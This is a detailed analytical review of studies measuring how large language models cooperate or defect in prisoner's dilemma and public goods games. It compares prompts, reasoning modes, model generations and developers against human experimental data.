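Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, found a difference in the opposite direction from the human one. They repeated a 2014 experiment by David Rand and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights are not public, and told the models to act as a human would. Players sat in a ring, and a player who cooperated paid to benefit every neighbour at once, so this was not strictly a two-player game. When each player had two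 neighbours, the benefit was six times the cost, so K was 5/7 for each pair.

People cooperated more when their neighbours stayed the same than in the "well-mixed" condition, where they met others at random. GPT-4 cooperated more in the well-mixed condition. GPT-3.5 did not sustain cooperation in the fixed ring, and its rate swung up and down every second round. Han and colleagues show these rates only in graphs, as averages over five runs with eight copies of the model. They compare the well-mixed condition to a one-shot game, but a player in a group of eight who meets two others per round will meet any given player every three or four rounds on average.

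GPT-4 seems to start by cooperating and to continue as long as others do. If eight copies all follow this rule, none gives another a reason to stop, regardless of how they are paired. People in a well-mixed group soon meet a defector. The lack of a drop in the models' cooperation may therefore be partly due to each model playing with copies of itself, rather than to how it treats strangers.

The closest evidence on Qwen has the same problem. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four Qwen 2.5 models play a public goods game for ten rounds and showed them one another's earlier contributions. People in this game usually start by contributing about half their money, then give less over time. Qwen's contributions stayed flat or rose at all six model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Seeing a history was therefore not enough to make the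 models reduce their contributions as people do, but the partners in that history had been generous.

Qwen did respond to the description of the game, contributing more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But it did not cut its contribution in the last round, even when the prompt pointed that round out. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response suited to the type of game rather than working out what to do in each round. If so, telling a model that its partners will change affects its choices only if the model associates that statement with a different type of game.

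### One-shot games in Barcelona

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, report a much closer match. Their human data come from *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016), for which 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona made 8,366 choices, about 15 each. They played every game with a random partner and random payoffs, and earned tickets for a lottery with shopping coupons as prizes.

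R was always 10 points and P always 5, while T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. Of the 121 resulting games, only the 25 with T above 10 and S below 5 are prisoner's dilemmas. In most of the others, defection is not the dominant action, and in some a selfish player should cooperate. In the 25 prisoner's dilemmas, where K ranges from 1/3 to 0.71, people cooperated 29 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

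Much of that cooperation came from a minority. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues sorted the visitors by how they played across all the games: 17 per cent cooperated in almost every game, and 12 per cent cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs. If everyone else always defected in the prisoner's dilemmas, these two groups would produce a cooperation rate of 23 per cent (17 plus half of 12).

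Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave the 121 games to Llama, Qwen and Mistral 7B, 20 times each. Averaged over all the games, people cooperated 48 per cent of the time, Llama 40 per cent, Qwen 57 per cent and Mistral 72 per cent. Because these averages cover all the games, they don't give a rate for the prisoner's dilemma. The paper shows the models' rates for individual games only as colours in a chart, but its measures of fit set some limits on what those rates could be.

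To measure fit, the researchers took the difference between two cooperation rates in each game, squared it and averaged the squares over the 121 games. Between Qwen and the textbook solution, the result is 0.036. The textbook rate in a prisoner's dilemma is zero. Even if all of Qwen's departures from the textbook fell in the 25 prisoner's dilemmas, its average cooperation rate there could be no higher than

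√(121 × 0.036 / 25) = 0.42

The true figure is probably much lower, because Qwen is unlikely to have matched the textbook perfectly in the other 96 games. The same model cooperated in all 200 of its rounds in Gao and Raffo's study.

The average squared difference between Llama and people is 0.031, so the typical gap in a single game is √0.031, or about 18 percentage points. Some of that gap is noise, because each game was played only 20 times. People cooperate 29 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas, so if the gap is similar there, Llama's average is between 11 and 47 per cent. That range is too wide to confirm that Llama matches people.

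Llama's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's across the games, so Llama tended to cooperate in the same games as people did. But the games differ so much that the textbook solution, which no human population follows, also has a correlation of 0.78 with people's rates. A high correlation therefore mostly means that a model can distinguish games that reward cooperation from games that punish it. The experiment also had no fixed-partner condition, so it cannot show whether Llama treats strangers differently from lasting partners.

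### Same models, opposite results

Much of the contrast between the two studies probably comes from how the models answered. Gao and Raffo accepted only a single letter. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried this, Llama's choices looked almost random. Its human-like pattern emerged in stages as they asked for a longer answer, told the model to group the four outcomes by its own choice and compare them, and then filtered out answers with faulty reasoning. Qwen's choices followed a pattern even with one-letter answers, but the pattern became clearer when the model could explain its choice.

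The studies also described the game differently. Cera Palatsi and colleagues started from the human experiment's instructions and rewrote them whenever the models went wrong. They stressed that the game had only one round, because the models had tended to cooperate to influence later rounds that did not exist. They removed words such as "opponent" and "cooperate", which seemed to trigger memorised examples, and stated that each player's prize depended only on that player's own points. Gao and Raffo mentioned many rounds and a total to maximise over all of them, which encourages the long-term reasoning that Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried to prevent.

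Gao and Raffo also cast the model as a human, while Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave it no character beyond the standard "helpful assistant". Even the format of such a description can change cooperation a great deal. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had copies of a model play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and varied only the format of the player's description in the prompt. This reduced GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98 to 23 per cent, but changed that of the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most 8 percentage points.

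Changing how the prompt presented past rounds, for example as a table or as a narrative, moved cooperation by at most 14 points in any of the four models that Ye and colleagues tested. The wording of the history is therefore unlikely to explain differences as large as Qwen's, but leaving the history out is a bigger change than rewording it. People in both the Barcelona games and the shuffled Brussels games could have had a run of bad experiences with strangers, but Llama in Barcelona and the models in Brussels did not.

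Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried several versions of their prompt and filter, and kept those that produced the most cooperation in games where cooperating is plainly best for both players. This is a reasonable check that a model understands the rules, and they did not select for similarity to people in prisoner's dilemmas at this stage. But they then made Llama their main model because it was the closest of the three to the human data, and the best of three will usually seem to match people better than a model chosen in advance.

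The filter may also have lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas. A second model, Qwen, judged each answer using six worked examples. Only one of them is a prisoner's dilemma, and the answer marked "good" in it is to defect. If that example led Qwen to reject arguments for cooperating, Llama would have replayed those games until Qwen accepted an answer, and its cooperation rate would have moved towards the low human rate for reasons unrelated to how people think.

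Cera Palatsi and colleagues have set up a fairer test. They ran Llama on 320 games that the festival visitors had not played, including 25 prisoner's dilemmas with higher values of T, and preregistered the design for a human experiment. The experiment's results would show whether the prompt captures something general about human choices or only fits the games used to develop it.

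## Reasoning models and the models of 2026 that defect

Llama's choices in the Barcelona games became more like people's when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but several larger models switched from cooperation to defection when they reasoned. By 2026, nearly all the newer models in one-shot tests defected almost every time, including one that answered without writing out any reasoning.

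The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes language models as "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma, citing 100-round games played by the older models GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3. A major limitation of the newer results is that both studies of the most recent models instructed every model to maximise its own points, which in a single game means defecting.

### Give 100 points or keep them

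*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared five pairs of models. In each pair, one model reasoned at length before answering and the other did not. Each player had 100 points and chose, at the same time as the partner, whether to keep them or give them to the partner, who would receive double. The payoffs are therefore 300 for T, 200 for R, 100 for P and 0 for S, which makes K 1/3. The Japanese students faced the same payoffs in their 100-yen games.

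The prompt gave the models no aim beyond taking part in a study and answering the question. It ended by stating that everything else, including any future interaction, was uncertain. Li and Shirado included this statement to avoid the change in behaviour that a known last round can cause. Each model made only one choice per conversation, but it was not told that the game was one-shot. Because possible further rounds can favour cooperation, low cooperation rates under this prompt are more informative about one-shot play than high ones.

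| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | o1: 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 3% | DeepSeek-R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking: 96% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-30B: 100% | Qwen3-30B with extended thinking: 0% |

Each rate comes from 100 answers. No people played the game in the study, so its comparison with people is only an analogy. The study's title comes from a 2012 experiment by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, in which people who decided quickly were more likely to contribute to a public goods game than those who took longer. The models show a similar contrast, since o1 took 26 seconds to answer on average and GPT-4o took 2. But the pattern in people is uncertain, because later experiments on speed and cooperation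 had mixed results.

Other experiments with the same K allow a more direct comparison with people, whose cooperation rates were 34 per cent for the Californian participants who played once and 45 per cent for the Japanese students. None of the ten rates in the table lies between 16 and 95 per cent. The five models with reasoning average 23 per cent, not very far below the Californians, but four of them almost always defected and the fifth almost always cooperated.

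The cooperative choice was always Option A and listed first, so a preference for that option may explain some of the high cooperation rates, and reasoning may have weakened that preference. Li and Shirado leave randomising the order to future work.

### How much of the change comes from reasoning

GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart and may differ in much more than reasoning. The comparisons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B isolate the effect of reasoning better, because the experimenters ran each model with extended thinking on and off. With thinking on, Qwen3-30B went from always cooperating to never cooperating, while Claude cooperated only 4 fewer times out of 100. Li and Shirado count Claude's drop as statistically significant, but an exact test gives a 12 per cent chance of a gap that large between two identical models. DeepSeek-V3 already defected 97 times out of 100 without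 reasoning, so its pair provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning.

The strongest evidence that reasoning can cause defection comes from a four-player public goods game in which each player contributed either 100 points or nothing. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of games when it answered at once. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, contributions fell by roughly 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it contributed in only 33 per cent of games. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half. The model was the same throughout, so the change must come from the prompts.

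GPT-4o wrote those steps itself. One of its five-step chains ended with accounting for uncertainty and maximising self-interest, although nobody had told it to be selfish. Analysing the game step by step may have led the model to adopt the self-interested aim of textbook players. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their one-round games, GPT-4o had to give a reason before choosing and cooperated far less than it did here, though their prompt also differed in other ways.

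Defection in this game doesn't necessarily show indifference to other players. In the dictator game, DeepSeek-V3 gave away an average of 49 of its 100 points and o1 gave away 42. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a model gives its points away and its partner doesn't, the model ends with nothing and the partner with 300. A player who likes equal shares but expects the other to defect would therefore share in the dictator game and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Only Qwen3-30B with extended thinking was clearly ungenerous in both games, giving away an average of 10 points in the dictator game.

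In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado offer a tentative explanation. Companies train chatbots on human feedback, which rewards considerate answers, whereas reasoning techniques have roots in programs built to beat people at poker, a game in which one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker seems remote. A simpler explanation is that the argument for defection takes only two comparisons, so a model that writes out the payoffs will probably find it. Neither explanation accounts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could use about 6,000 tokens for reasoning and still gave its points away 96 times out of 100.

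### Six models with orders to maximise their points

Tewolde and colleagues published their benchmark, CoopEval, in April 2026. It mainly tests arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, such as repeated play and binding contracts, and uses the one-shot game as a baseline. Its prisoner's dilemma uses Li and Shirado's payoffs divided by 100. The prompt calls the actions A0 and A1, doesn't name the game, and tells the model near the start that its objective is to maximise its total points.

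Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) defected in nearly all one-shot games. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, cooperated about half the time. Each model played every model, including itself, in both seats, and the researchers ran each combination three times, so each model made only 36 choices in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The published scores allow a rough check on the cooperation rates. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the co-player 2, so a player's average score is

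score = 1 − own cooperation rate + 2 × co-players' cooperation rate

The average score over all the players equals 1 plus the overall cooperation rate. It was 1.097, so the six models together cooperated in 9.7 per cent of their choices. If GPT-4o made all the cooperative choices, its own rate was 58 per cent. With 36 choices, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so that rate is compatible with the Japanese students' 45 per cent.

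GPT-4o's cooperation seems to come from poor strategy rather than generosity. Tewolde and colleagues found examples in which it recognised that one action was dominant but still randomised between the two to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in rock-paper-scissors, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma it only lowers the player's score. Across all the models' written reasoning in the single games, only a few of Gemini's answers appealed to trust or the common good. A model can therefore cooperate about as often as people do because it makes mistakes while trying to maximise its own score.

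The other models were following the instruction when they defected, and they mostly cooperated when cooperation served the same aim. By the same calculation from average scores, cooperation rose to about 77 per cent when the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing with the same partner after each round, and to about 84 per cent when players could first agree on binding payments. People in paid experiments also have a reason to earn more, but they are free to care about their partner. A closer human comparison would be an experiment that tells people to consider only their own earnings.

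The instruction alone does not guarantee defection. GPT-4o also received it, as did the small open-weight models in Gao and Raffo's 100-round games, and most of those small models cooperated more than people. The newer models in CoopEval seem better at working out what the instruction implies.

### Defection without written reasoning

Gemini 3 Flash defected as consistently with reasoning switched off and instructions to give only its answer as it did with reasoning on. Reasoning before answering therefore can't be the only reason models defect.

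Tewolde and colleagues cite Qwen3-30B as a second model that defects without reasoning. It is not a reasoning model, but they told it to think step by step and explain itself, so it reasoned in writing before it chose. In Li and Shirado's earlier test, Qwen3-30B always cooperated when extended thinking was off. Tewolde and colleagues used a newer version of the model, asked for written steps and told it to maximise its points, and any of these changes could explain why it defected. Most of the evidence against written reasoning as the cause of defection therefore comes from Gemini.

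Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models, including those that answer without reasoning first, on text that earlier models produced while reasoning. A model could then learn the conclusions and reproduce them without writing out the steps. Reasoning would still cause the defection, but through training rather than while the model answers. They do not test this. A direct test would compare two copies of one model, only one of which had trained on such text.

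The instruction may be a simpler explanation. A capable model told to maximise its points may find the dominant action without writing out any reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time without reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash almost never did, but only the newer model was told to maximise its points. The difference could come from the model, the instruction or both. Giving Li and Shirado's prompt to Gemini 3 Flash would help to separate these possibilities.

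### A co-player who thinks the same way

Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues repeated the single-game test with newer models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, published in August 2026. They kept the payoffs and the instruction to maximise points, and asked every model to reason before answering. The two studies share a lead author and much of their method, so the newer study extends the result to more models but does not independently check the prompt.

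The nine models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and GPT-4o. Each gave ten answers per question. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in the ordinary game. Ten answers are weak evidence about any one model, since a model that cooperated a quarter of the time would still defect in all ten about 6 per cent of the time. But it is very unlikely that chance produced the same result in eight models.

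Kundu and colleagues then added a few sentences to the prompt, telling the model that its co-player's decision-making was similar to its own by a given percentage, from 0 to 100. They defined similarity as how alike the two were in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same problem. They also stressed in the prompt that both players were independently trying to maximise their own points and had the same information.

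Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma and Qwen always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

The models that switched often reasoned roughly as follows, here with 60 per cent similarity:

1. There is a 60 per cent chance that the co-player will reach the same decision as I do, and a 40 per cent chance that it will decide independently and defect.
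2. If I cooperate, I get 2 points when it does the same and 0 otherwise, so I expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points.
3. If I defect, it defects in either case, so I get 1 point.
4. Cooperating therefore earns more.

Under this reasoning, the two actions earn the same at 50 per cent similarity, and cooperation is better at any higher level. This break-even point stays the same if an independent co-player sometimes cooperates, because that adds the same amount to both expected scores. A few answers instead assumed that a co-player who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one, which raises the break-even point to 75 per cent.

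| Similarity | Expected points from cooperating | From defecting, if the co-player otherwise defects | From defecting, if the co-player otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100 per cent similarity. It reasoned that A1, the defecting action, was dominant, and that a co-player reasoning the same way would also choose it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent in its reasoning. Its cooperation rose to 70 per cent at 80 per cent similarity, then fell to zero at higher levels, where it argued much as GPT-5.4 mini did.

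The two arguments correspond to rival theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, so the player should defect. Under evidential decision theory, it also matters what the choice indicates about the co-player, so the player should cooperate when the two are very similar. GPT-5.4 mini's refusal to cooperate is therefore not simply a failure to understand the prompt.

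### Cooperation for selfish reasons

The six models that switched seem to have cooperated for the same reason they had defected, which was to raise their own payoff. In their written reasoning, they treated their own payoff as important at every level of similarity and rarely mentioned the total for both players. Their behaviour when the payoffs changed also supports this explanation. Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to a player's score whenever the co-player cooperated, which lowers the break-even point from 50 to 20 per cent similarity. Adding 7 points lowers it to roughly 10 per cent. In these games, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma were already cooperating almost every time at similarities of 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 does not change the break-even point, and it hardly changed the models' behaviour.

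Longer reasoning did not always favour defection either. Gemini 3 Flash moved from defection to cooperation at all four reasoning settings (from no written reasoning to high effort), most abruptly at high effort. Reasoning seems to have brought it closer to whichever action earned more under its assumptions. That action is defection in the ordinary one-shot game, as in most of Li and Shirado's pairs, but cooperation with a sufficiently similar co-player.

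But some of the cooperation does not reflect careful calculation. When the prompt described the co-player as a certain percentage different instead of similar, Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some games when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but described it as unavailable. In another test, Gemini and Claude responded to a score based on random coin tosses or die rolls, which contains no information about how the co-player will choose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored this score, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when it was 100. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more willing to help a stranger who shared their birthday.

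The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from how often five of the models gave the same answers to sets of questions. When the questions were moral dilemmas, the models averaged 1.728 points in the prisoner's dilemma, which implies a cooperation rate of 73 per cent. That is close to the maximum of 80 per cent if GPT-5.4 mini, one of the five, always defects. When the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models often disagreed, the cooperation rate was 2 per cent. The models, payoffs and instruction to maximise points were the same in both cases.

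### New models and neutral instructions

Kundu and colleagues tested the newest models in these one-shot games, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and told all of them to maximise their own points. Li and Shirado gave no such instruction, but the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. The newer models' near-zero cooperation rates therefore don't show how they would play if the prompt left the aim open, as experiments with people usually do.

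*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which compares reasoning and non-reasoning models, describes the game more neutrally. Each player invests in project green, the cooperative choice, or project blue. If both choose green, they get 5 points each, and if both choose blue, they get 3 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue gets 7 points and the other gets 2. K is 0.4. The description does not name the game or tell the player what to aim for. The models take a quiz on the rules, which also covers types of reputation and how the experiment matches players. A model may therefore know something about its co-player's record, which a player in an anonymous one-shot game would not.

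## Twenty-five models from seven developers

Affonso tested 25 language models from seven developers, the widest comparison so far across companies and versions. The example prompt doesn't give the player a goal. But the games last ten rounds, so none of the results is a one-shot rate. Average cooperation ranges from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The tenth round is closer to a one-shot game, because nobody can reward or punish a player after it. In that round, three of Anthropic's four larger models cooperated more than half the time, while the five Google and OpenAI models with published figures almost never did.

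### Ten rounds against models and fixed rules

In the standard game, T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so K is 0.4. The prompt gives the rules, the number of rounds and the full history of play, with neutral letters for the actions. There are three other versions: "harsh" raises T to 7, "medium" raises it to 6, and "mild" sets T, R, P and S to 4, 3, 2 and 0. In the harsh version, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would earn by always cooperating, so a cooperation rate of 50 per cent in that version could come from two players coordinating very well.

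Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed rules, with five games per pairing. The nine larger models played only the fixed rules, once each. The 13 rules for the prisoner's dilemma include always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random and tit for tat.

### What the headline rates average

Affonso's main figure presents the headline rates as prisoner's dilemma rates, but according to a note in the supplement, they cover all ten cooperation games in the study. These include public goods games and the El Farol bar game, in which players decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. The published counts don't quite fit either description. The 25 rates come from a total of 7,668 games, the same as the number of ten-round games that Affonso reports, but the El Farol game lasts 20 rounds. The counts also include nine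 responses per game to a co-player who either cooperated or defected, which fits a two-player game better than a four-player public goods game.

The rates therefore probably come mostly from the four prisoner's dilemmas, but perhaps not entirely. Four versions against 13 rules make 52 games, or 64 with three general-purpose rules added, but Claude Opus 4.6 played 72. Either some games ran more than once or the average includes another game with two choices.

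Even if every game was a prisoner's dilemma, these figures would not be comparable with the human one-shot rate of 37 per cent that Affonso cites alongside them, because the averages cover repeated play and depend heavily on the co-players. A player using tit for tat cooperates in all ten rounds with a co-player who always cooperates, but only in the first round with one who always defects. The same strategy therefore averages 100 per cent with the first co-player and 10 per cent with the second.

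Claude Opus 4.6 played much like this. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after a co-player cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. Its average would have been very different with a different list of fixed rules.

### First and last rounds

Results for single rounds are easier to interpret. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) collects data on people from earlier experiments, three of which used ten-round games of known length. The table shows each person's first ten-round game, because a model also starts each game with no memory of earlier ones.

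| Players | First round | Last round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 32% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 1% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 0% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| People (three experiments) | 36–61% | 14–22% | 17–52% |

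Of the three human experiments, the one with payoffs closest to Affonso's standard game (K = 0.45) had 60 per cent cooperation in the first round and 20 per cent in the last. The larger Claude models were above the human range in both rounds. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro started above it and ended below it, and GPT-5 Nano was below it throughout. However, the people played other people, while the larger models played against fixed rules.

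Some of these differences do not show in the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 have almost the same average, but last-round cooperation rose from 32 per cent in the first to 59 per cent in the second, a change too large to put down to chance. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged well above 50 per cent but almost never cooperated in the last round. Models can also match people at first and diverge later. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eight of eleven models contributed about as much to a public good as people in the first round, but their contributions did not decline afterwards as people's do.

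### How far the last round can stand in for a one-shot game

The last round of a repeated game gives a selfish player the same incentives as a one-shot game, and experienced human players cooperate at similar rates in both. In Dal Bó's experiment, reported in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, people cooperated 9 per cent of the time in one-shot games. In that experiment's two-round and four-round games, Embrey and colleagues found last-round cooperation rates of 10 to 25 per cent at first and 5 to 12 per cent after some practice.

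But a player in a last round may want to reward or punish a co-player's earlier moves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56 per cent of ninth rounds and 57 per cent of tenth rounds, so the end of the game had no visible effect. Because it hardly ever cooperated after a defection, its last-round rate depends largely on how many co-players were still cooperating. It might cooperate more often in a one-shot game, where the co-player has not defected. It might also cooperate less often, since a model that ignores the end of a long game could still recognise that defection gives the higher payoff when there is only one round. Affonso suggests that the larger Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not be reasoning backward from the end.

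Gemini 3 Pro's zero is easier to interpret, because the model cooperated in 54 per cent of ninth rounds but in none of the 61 tenth rounds. It probably cooperates only when more rounds will follow. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell almost as sharply, from 47 per cent of ninth rounds to 1 of 68 tenth rounds, though Affonso describes this pattern as typical of Google's models.

GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2 per cent of first rounds, even though later rounds gave it a reason to cooperate, so it would probably defect in a one-shot game too. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 13 per cent of first rounds here, but gave its points away 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's experiment. Option A was always the cooperative choice in that experiment, so a preference for Option A could explain much of the difference, though the wording of the two games also differed.

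*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) used the same standard payoffs and also told the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds. In every game, GPT-5 cooperated until the last round and then defected. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round. Teo, whose Qwen models also didn't defect at the end, suggests that only larger models can reason backward from a known last round, but the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that size alone isn't enough.

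The two studies also report different results for Llama 3.3 70B. It cooperated in every round in Pal and colleagues' study but only 20 per cent of the time in Affonso's. Even after a co-player cooperated, its rate in Affonso's study was 14 per cent, so the co-players' behaviour can't explain the gap. The format of the question is a more likely cause, because Pal and colleagues always used L for cooperation and R for defection, and asked for a single character with no explanation.

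When they added a sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost all the time, even though the game had several rounds. This complicates comparisons with recent one-shot studies. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 57 per cent cooperation in Affonso's games, but it was given the same kind of instruction in the one-shot games where it defected, so its near-zero cooperation rate there could come from the instruction, the single round or both.

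### Developer or size?

Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or ability to reason. The supplementary table cited as evidence gives only an average for each developer and does not cover the other factors. Some of the averages also don't match the individual models' rates. For example, Anthropic's six models average 60 per cent, but the table gives 55.

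Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in their published cooperation rates, but seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. Splitting the models by size, into the nine larger ones and the other sixteen, accounts for 36 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a random split. On this rough test, the developer is not clearly a better predictor than the size of the model.

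This test can't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models also faced different co-players, so it is fairer to compare developers within each group. Anthropic led only among the larger models. Of the nine larger models, which all faced fixed rules, Anthropic's four averaged between 69 and 72 per cent, and the highest of the other five was Gemini 3 Pro at 56. Among the smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 40 per cent, behind Gemini 3 Flash at 57, GPT-4o Mini at 50 and Qwen 3.5 Flash at 49.

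Differences between co-players also exaggerate the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku's co-players had cooperated in 50 per cent of the rounds it was responding to, and Opus's in 72 per cent. Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after cooperation and 5.1 per cent after defection. With co-players as cooperative as Opus's, its rate after the first round would be

0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1 = 51 per cent

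instead of the actual 37. Opus's rate was 68 per cent, so the gap would shrink from 31 points to 17. This correction may go too far, because some of the fixed rules return cooperation and Opus partly earned its co-players' good behaviour.

Within a model family, larger models seem to cooperate more. After a co-player cooperated, GPT-4.1 cooperated 72 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 63 per cent and GPT-4.1 Nano 35 per cent. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post about roughly 10,000 repeated games between more than 100 models, also reports that larger models defect less than smaller ones in the same series.

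Reasoning made little difference to cooperation in Affonso's games, unlike in most of the model pairs Li and Shirado compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated on average 40 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 39 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 29 per cent without it and 27 per cent with it.

### From one version to the next

Affonso reports that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. The trends look less simple when models are compared only with others of the same type.

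| Model line | Average cooperation, oldest version first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3%; GPT-4.1: 38.5%; GPT-5: 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1%; GPT-5: 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3%; 2.5: 28.5%; 3: 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2%; 3.1: 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5: 69.0%; 4.6: 70.9% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5: 70.4%; 4.6: 71.5% |

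OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, but the paper's "33-fold" decline compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller type of model. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell eightfold. Defection rose from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent between those two models, which is less than double, although Affonso warns that a company switching from one to the other would get a model that defects 33 times as often. OpenAI's larger models show no steady decline, because GPT-5.4 reversed most of the drop in cooperation seen in GPT-5.3. Google's Flash models clearly became more cooperative, but its newer Pro model cooperated about 20 points less than the older one.

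A second data set gives a different result for OpenAI's models. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked newer models to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared them with strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had written for an earlier study. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then played 1,000-round matches as computer programs. In a simulated population of 12 players, the types that earned more points became more common until one took over. When the three types started in equal numbers, aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of runs with GPT-4o's strategies but only 2 per cent with GPT-5.4 Mini's. The figure fell from 4 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

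These figures measure how well the strategies perform, not how cooperative a model is by default, because the prompt told the model which attitude to write for. The neutral strategies are the closest to a default. GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies cooperated 88 per cent of the time when they played each other, and those of the other three new models almost always did. But cooperation can earn very high scores over 1,000 rounds, so these rates are weak evidence about one-shot play.

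Zúñiga Bolívar also finds that outcomes correlate most strongly with the developer, but warns against treating the developer as the cause. Each developer's model converted its own strategies into code, so differences in programming skill could affect the results. The two Google models also differed from each other more than some models from different companies did. Zúñiga Bolívar notes a conflicting result in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. That paper's simulations used much larger populations and a different process for spreading strategies, and either difference might explain the conflict.

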